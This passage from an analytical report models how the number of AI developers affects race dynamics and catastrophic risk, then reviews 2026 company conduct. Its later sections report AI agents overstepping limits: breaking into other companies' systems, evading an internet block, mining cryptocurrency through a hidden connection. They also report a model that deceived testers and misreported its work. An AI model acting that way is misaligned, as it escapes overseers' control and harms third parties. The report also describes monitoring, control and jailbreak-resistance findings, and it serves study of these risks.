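In the milder race, however, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3% when teams know only their own capability.

Each team is less careful when it has more rivals. With two teams, only those with a capability below 1.5 take any risk, and with five teams everyone below 3 does. But the most capable team wins, and the best of five is usually very capable, so the chance that the winner is a team that took risks falls from 9% to 7.8%. Such a winner also tends to be closer to the cutoff, where teams take less risk, so its average chance of causing a disaster falls from one in three to one in six. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of disaster of 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

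Adding teams lowers the risk only in a narrow range of cases. If e stays at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8. Even at μ = 5, the risk is lowest with four teams and is back up to 10% with nine, because all nine are taking risks.

It also requires developers to know their own capability but not their rivals'. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams knew almost nothing about either, because they couldn't tell how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. In 2026, unreleased models are still hidden, but published test scores put the leading developers closer to the case where everyone's capability is public, in which an extra team always increases the danger.

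In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so an extra team increases risk only by adding racing pressure. If losing teams can also cause accidents, the true effect of adding a team would be larger. But the model also assumes that a newcomer is as likely as any other team to be the best, which overstates the influence of a developer that starts far behind.

### A fixed pool of resources

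*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that its AGI brings "doom" but delays the AGI's arrival.

In one formal model, the industry's total resources stay the same however many firms there are. If the industry has 100 units of compute, two firms have 50 each and ten firms have 10 each. Splitting the same pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. This result does not cover a newcomer that adds compute to the total.

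They also find a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger industries, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win.

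Firms can have reason to keep racing to build AGI even when all of them would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and that every firm loses 3 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the winner's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so AGI is worth building. If a crowded race raises the risk to 30%, the winner's expected payoff falls to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built AGI. But one of ten equal firms expects 0.07 − 0.9 = −0.83 if it stays in the race and −0.9 if it leaves and the other nine carry on at the same risk, so it stays.

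When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The critical size also determines how those resources affect safety. Below it, they can make AGI safer, because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above it, they make catastrophe more likely, probably because a firm that expects AGI to leave it worse off, whoever builds it, has less to protect and so puts more of the extra resources into winning.

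Limiting each company's chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project would also help, because private firms would respond by being more careful. This is an unusual case of a new entrant making the race safer, and it depends on the project putting safety before speed. Nobody knows whether an industry with three or ten leading developers is above or below the critical size.

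### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model uses concrete numbers, mostly from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and developers that arrive earlier are more likely to win it.

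Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. But it also exposes the world to dangerous systems for more months. V is the net benefit of one more month, measured as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the danger summed over the whole period. If the cumulative hazard is H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

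Suppose that N identical developers each contribute an equal part of the danger, and that one of them speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier. This adds only V/N to the total hazard, because the other developers have not changed their speed. In return, the developer gets its profits a month sooner, which is worth the discount rate r. It also improves its chance of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ is the advantage from each month's head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The developer stops speeding up when the added danger just balances these gains:

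V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a race:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule that sets one pace for everyone, no company can take the prize from another and the companies together bear all the danger, so the condition is V = r. With three developers, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 7.5% and π is one half. A racing developer then accepts another month's delay only if it would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

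The table shows what happens with other numbers of developers. The gain and the required reduction are both in points of cumulative hazard.

| Developers | Private gain from arriving a month earlier | Reduction required for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Months to reach expert-beating AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
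| 3 | 2.75 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.50 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The risk is the same with four developers as with five because in both cases they spend the maximum 95% on capability research, with the other 5% reserved for safety.

The 75% for three developers is an input that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half of their compute on capability research, as the scenario assumes. The model itself predicts the change from one row to another.

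A realistic agreement would probably not lower the risk to 6%, since that requires companies to spread an 18-month transition over almost six years. If the common rule may delay AI by at most 12 months, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 47%, only slightly better than the 53% for a race between two developers. In this model, then, going from three competitors to two reduces the risk nearly as much as an agreed one-year delay.

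The size of the prize matters about as much. With three developers, the risk falls from 75% to 49% if the prize makes up a quarter of what they stand to gain instead of half. Halving the advantage from a head start also lowers the risk to 49%.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe for three racing developers, instead of 75%. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% case. A racing developer would accept a month's delay if it reduced cumulative hazard by at least 1.7 points, about seven times the reduction needed under the common rule. The ratio was 33 in the 75% case.

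Competition for the prize also explains less of the danger in the 25% case than in the 75% case. In the 75% case, if developers stopped competing for the prize, they would slow down enough to cut the risk to 12%. If they kept competing but each took full account of the danger it created for the others, the risk would fall only to 33%. Gan removes the two causes in both orders, averages the results, and attributes 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to competition for the prize. In the 25% case, the share is 44%.

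If the risk is below about 12%, three developers spend more than half of their compute on capability research whatever the value of κ. This is true even without a prize, because each developer bears only a third of the danger it adds. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but Gan argues that the figure used in this model should be higher because the model assumes that companies go through the dangerous period at full speed.

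### One careful developer, more safety research and open findings

If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three slowed to that pace. The rivals also slow down a little, so in this model a careful developer can reduce the risk somewhat on its own.

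Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect, because developers respond to the lower danger by speeding up. If every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they all spend the remaining 75% on capability research, and the risk of the race falls to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common pace, the risk would be 4%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that sets no limit on speed.

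Similarly, developers speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement therefore lowers the risk from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach if they kept their old pace.

If every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, they all stay at the same level. None can get ahead, so there is no reason to race for the prize. A developer that does more research also brings the danger forward at every company, so it bears the full consequences for its own future profits. The condition becomes V = r, as under the common rule, whatever the number of developers.

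This result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. Any delay gives the developer that made the discovery a head start, and private research brings back the incentive to race. The formal model leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the published findings, and people who would use them to cause harm. Many developers publish the weights of a finished AI model but keep their methods secret, which would not meet the condition.

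### Whether each developer adds danger

Gan's main calculation assumes that adding a developer does not change the total danger if everyone keeps the same pace. Ten developers are then as dangerous together as three at that pace, so each of the ten is less dangerous than each of the three. The assumption is meant to separate racing pressure from the accident argument, but it also causes some of the racing.

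In the table of results, the private gain from arriving a month earlier is highest with three developers and falls slightly as more developers share the prize. Developers still race harder in a field of four than in a field of three, because in the model each causes only a quarter of the total danger instead of a third.

Gan also tries the more natural assumption that every developer brings its own fixed amount of danger. Racing pressure is then greatest with three developers. Five developers require the same reduction for a month's delay as two do, 7.5 points, so they choose the same pace, but they create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard. Total risk still rises with every developer added from one to five, but beyond three the increase comes from having more places where an accident can happen, not from racing pressure.

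If extra developers are dangerous because they make everyone hurry, a speed limit that applies to all of them solves most of the problem. But if the danger is that each one can have its own accident, a rule such as a cap on each company's risk has to become stricter as the number of developers grows.

### When two firms slow down without a government

In the models so far, developers choose a policy once and keep to it, but real companies watch one another and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' full speed. There is no risk while the more capable of the two AIs is below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes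 possible, and a wider gap never makes that disaster less likely.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both stay exactly at the safety threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to each firm's profit growth. If the effective rate of disaster is lower than that, the firms race, and no agreement to stay at the threshold can last.

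The cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. Such a firm gives up (1 − g)α in growth when it slows to the threshold, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. If the rate of disaster exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader at the threshold still gains by slowing down, at least for a while, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't last.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, both firms would do better by holding back.

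With α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at 90% of full speed. Faster safety progress thus makes voluntary restraint much easier, which is the opposite of its effect on speed in Gan's model. Fiercer rivalry (a larger β) reduces the lower cutoff but does not change the higher one, so it widens the range in which the outcome depends on expectations.

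Firms that start far beyond the safety threshold will race even in the equilibrium that favours restraint, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can develop a better model unseen for months can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Between the cutoffs, restraint survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Independent evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that secrecy helps, because the teams in their model choose their safety levels once and can't punish a rival that speeds up.

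Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their results don't show how much harder restraint would be with a third. The results do show that profit-seeking rivals might hold back without a law if the danger is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

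### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI now or test it privately and deploy later. Deployment reveals for certain whether the AI is safe, while private tests miss some unsafe products. A firm that deploys early keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later, but it pays damages if its product turns out to be unsafe.

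Take a case in which the firms' technologies are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. A safe product earns the whole market a profit of 1 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs 1 in damages. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits:

| What the firms do | Tests catch 75% of unsafe products, early firm keeps 60% of the market | Tests catch 90%, early firm keeps 90% |
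|---|---|---|
| Both deploy early | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |
| One deploys early, the other waits | 0.04 for the early firm, 0.16 for the other | 0.16 for the early firm, 0.04 for the other |
| Both wait and test | 0.07 each | 0.14 each |

With the weaker tests and the smaller advantage, each firm prefers to wait whatever the other does, because it can learn from the other's experience without deploying early itself. Each gets 0.07, but would have gotten 0.10 if both had deployed early. With the better tests and the larger advantage, each firm prefers to deploy early whatever the other does. This is the usual race to the bottom, and each firm gets 0.10 instead of the 0.14 it would have gotten if both had waited.

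"Too little" here means too little for the firms' joint profits. The model also assumes that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it after one period. When the risk is an irreversible catastrophe, a company does no damage by holding back to watch its rival. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, the best outcome is usually for neither firm to deploy early. The "too little" result is more relevant to ordinary product failures than to loss of control.

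Similar technologies also make a race to the bottom more likely in this model. If one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too, so each firm expects to face a competitor later and has more reason to claim the market early. In the accident formula, by contrast, similarity makes an extra developer less dangerous, and no model here combines the two effects.

### Assumptions that decide the direction

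Whether an extra competitor raises the risk depends partly on whether delay makes AI safer. In Gan's model, delay helps only because safety research accumulates. If developers learned nothing from that research, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing developers nor those under a common rule would slow down. A competitor that made everyone hurry would then do no harm by speeding them up. People who think today's safety research will be of little use for much more capable systems have less reason to worry about racing pressure, though they have more reason to worry about AI in general.

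The effect of adding a competitor also depends on how strong it is. In Gan's contest, a fourth developer level with the other three has a 25% chance of winning the prize, but one that arrives a year later has a 12% chance. A newcomer that far behind has less influence on the leaders' pace, but it can still have an accident if it eventually builds the same systems. In a model such as Armstrong's, where only the winner's AI matters, the same newcomer would be almost harmless.

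A main argument for having more developers is that they can help contain one another's failures, but none of the models includes this possibility. Adding it can reverse the result. In the earlier containment example, each developer has a 5% risk of failure, and five developers can contain one failure but not two. The chance of an uncontained failure is 2.3% with five developers and 5% with one. If racing against four rivals doubled each developer's risk to 10%, the chance with five would rise to 8.1%, and a single developer would be safer. Under these assumptions, five developers are safer than one only if racing raises each developer's risk by less than about half, to below about 7.6%.

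## Whether developers differ in care and whether rivalry lowers it

Formal models can't show how much rivalry lowers developers' care, because how developers respond to competition is an assumption in those models. The evidence comes from one small experiment and from the conduct of AI companies, most of it in 2025 and 2026.

### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company racing against their partner's. Each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. Whoever got further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got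 50 each. Each round also paid both players 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

Only players who won or tied risked losing all their points from the race. The probability of this was a fixed maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the points.

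The main analysis covers 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards by 338 of the 471 people recruited. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, which were that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that a taste for gambling would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. People chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups.

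The researchers added the 10% group after seeing those results, and its members chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. This comparison is shaky because the groups played months apart and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

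The payoffs help explain why the level of risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
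| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player whose rival always plays safe can win by half a step with a single unsafe round, and the payoff is large even at the highest risk level. If the rival always plays unsafe, the player also does better by always playing unsafe than by playing safe, at all three risk levels. In this game a tiny lead is worth a great deal, which may not be true in AI development.

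The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm them. People were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In a simple analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Part of this may reflect pairs gradually taking more risks together. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the multiplier is only about 1.3 for players who had just played safe, and it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

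The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result is significant in only one of two versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). When both had just played unsafe, the estimates instead show that the player who was ahead was more likely to choose unsafe again. Every version leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

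The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of the number of developers. Every race had exactly two players, so it did not measure how much a first rival reduces care, or how much further rivals do. A reckless winner in the game hurt only itself, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders. That difference could make real developers more careful, or it could tempt them to take more risks because others would bear some of the harm. The game also lasted only 20 minutes, was played for a few pounds, and had no regulators, no colleagues who might resign and no way to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, helped to fund the work.

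Experts nevertheless take the danger of rivalry seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them about 24 risks in late 2025. On average, the experts gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions, and between 5% and 10% if organisations took practical ones. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. They are opinions, which many of the experts probably based on the same theories that the experiment tested.

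### Permission to match a careless rival

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025 and note that most such measures remain voluntary. In 2025, the frameworks of the three leading developers all allowed for the possibility that rivals would be less careful.

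OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

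Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the danger. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had the loosest wording. The company's decision to follow its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

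This reasoning applies better to misuse than to accidents. A terrorist who can already get help from a model without filters gains little when a second company drops its filters. But a second company that trains a dangerous system carelessly adds another risk of losing control, whatever the first company did.

Such clauses are also more likely to take effect when there are more developers. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, a company with two rivals has a 19% chance that at least one will do so, giving it an excuse to relax its own rules. With nine rivals, the chance is 61%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offending rival limits the damage, but it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the worst company.

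Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from a stricter set of measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if the required safeguards weren't ready, but committed to publishing regular risk reports. In September 2025, Google DeepMind tightened one part of its framework by extending safety reviews to some models that only its own staff use.

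OpenAI's rules have been changing too. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It considered the original, which dates largely from December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.)

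It is hard to say how much these documents bind a company. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

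### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's most visible decisions in 2026 went against the simple theory that racing makes developers less careful. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. A rival that skipped this monitoring could do about 20% more of the same work with the same chips.

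The new controls were soon tested when, on 20 September, a research model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said it expected teams to pause in serious cases if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give the order quickly for the control to help.

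On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failed to disclose what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

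This is good evidence that a leading company can cancel a launch for safety reasons while it has close rivals. But an agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to cancel too. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, with extra safeguards, despite giving it the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The cancellation did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

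The two pauses of known length add up to about 25 days. If OpenAI had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about one point on Epoch AI's capability index, where the best score rises by roughly 14 points a year. The total loss was probably larger, because OpenAI delayed its largest run for longer and also stopped some other work.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". OpenAI adds that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. It uses the example to argue for shared standards, so it has a reason to stress the disadvantage. At least one rival also slowed down. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models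 by six weeks, although it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

OpenAI was under pressure from bad publicity as well as from rivals. Its pauses followed break-ins that embarrassed the company, so they don't show how it would have acted if nobody outside had known. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

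### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown that these were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

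Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse and some accidents. It protects less against loss of control, which can happen before release, as OpenAI's September incident did during training. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that is careful about releases can therefore still take large risks in development.

Rivalry may also affect the two decisions differently. Customers, journalists and regulators see a bad release, but they don't notice when a company skips a training run and falls behind as a result. If so, racing pressure would reduce care most during training and internal use, where outsiders see least. The Axios report fits this pattern, although employees' fears are not a measure of how dangerous the models are.

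### Break-ins during tests

Several developers, including OpenAI, have lost control of their agents. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed, within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, that their models had broken into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reports that Google confirmed similar incidents in September.

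Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases that involved both human carelessness and bad model behavior. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

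These four companies are among the best-resourced developers, and three of them got the best grades in an independent safety rating in December 2025. Having only a few rich developers is evidently not enough to prevent such break-ins. But none of the break-ins was a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

The incidents at all four companies over the summer would be strong evidence of a common cause only if each company had been unlikely to have one. If each had a 20% chance, independently of the others, all four would have had an incident only 0.16% of the time. But if each had an 80% chance, all four would have had one 41% of the time without any link between them.

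The timing of the disclosures doesn't show whether the incidents were related either. According to ITPro, the Hugging Face revelations "sparked a wave of admissions". Once one company had admitted a break-in, the others had reason to search their own records, so the disclosures would have come out close together even if the incidents had been unrelated.

Still, there is some reason to expect a shared cause. Companies want agents that persist when a task gets hard, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Developers that reward persistence similarly will tend to produce agents that exceed their limits in similar ways. This probably applies to Chinese developers too. *Let It Flow*, a late-2025 paper by an Alibaba research team, describes an agent that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

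If developers share the cause, closing half of them would not help much, because the rest would still have the same flaw. Requiring all developers to keep test systems off the internet, as OpenAI now does with its training environments, would help more.

### Differences between companies and countries

Independent ratings show clear differences between developers. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It gave a D or D− to two other American companies, xAI and Meta, and to three Chinese companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

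Published frameworks show a sharper national divide. METR's 2025 review of frontier safety policies covered 12 companies, none of them Chinese. In December 2024, however, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed a set of safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their own models for faults by attacking them, to protect data and infrastructure, and to be more transparent. The commitments contain little about when a company should stop developing a model. Z.ai had also signed the international commitments made in Seoul earlier that year, whose signatories agreed to set such limits.

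Tests of the models themselves provide more direct evidence. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party.

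CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it isn't a disinterested judge. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too big for bias to explain. The results cover a model from May 2025 and measure misuse and hijacking, which are only part of safety. They also don't show whether weak safeguards come from indifference or a lack of money. Chinese developers earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and good safeguards need staff and compute.

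### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot AI took the unusual precaution of removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

Moonshot's filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Without the filtering, it would have scored 57.5 points higher, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. The rest probably came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the product.

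On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights, so a skilled user could now train the model on the missing material. Removing knowledge resists jailbreaks better than teaching a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned. OpenAI kept its model's hacking ability and controls access to it. That leaves more for an attacker to unlock, but OpenAI can monitor use, close accounts and withdraw the model.

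Moonshot gave up part of a test score that it could have advertised, which a company with no concern about misuse would be unlikely to do. It still released a freely available model that scored about two and a half times as high as its predecessor. That release did more to spread hacking ability than a careless developer would have done by keeping a slightly stronger model to itself.

### Poor care and poor disclosure

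An outsider can easily mistake a developer's secrecy for carelessness or its openness for danger. Suppose one company has 10 serious incidents and detects and publishes eight, while another has 40 and publishes two. Judging by the public record, the second company has a quarter as many incidents as the first, when it actually has four times as many. The record also depends on how thoroughly developers look for incidents. OpenAI has warned that its review of past tests may turn up more, which a developer that never searched its logs would not find.

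Safety ratings have the opposite bias. The Future of Life Institute relies heavily on companies' publications and questionnaire answers, so a secretive company gets a poor grade even if it is careful. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition of its ratings that Chinese companies have less of a tradition of voluntary self-regulation and already face government rules. Their low grades are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor care. The CAISI results don't have this problem, because anyone can test a published model without the developer's help.

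Disclosure also helps only if others can check it. OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text, as a common measure of progress. According to InfoCom, outsiders can't verify these figures because they come from the company's internal code.

Outside assessors could narrow the gap between what a company does and what the public knows. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI agreed to let in staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangement over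 time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says it falls short of Altman's promise. Under Apollo's terms, as he describes them, a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish a problem reported by an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

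## Whether export controls limit the number of capable developers

An export control is a law that restricts the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or knowledge to other countries. Since October 2022, the United States has used such laws to keep the best AI chips from Chinese companies. Chip controls seem to slow developers down more than they reduce their number. In June 2026, about half of the ten developers within a year of the frontier were Chinese, but none of the Chinese developers was within six months of it. A shortage of chips probably explains part of that gap.

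### A supply chain with few suppliers

Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because few companies can make them, and a developer that these companies refuse to supply has few alternatives. Nvidia and a handful of other American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor, and almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

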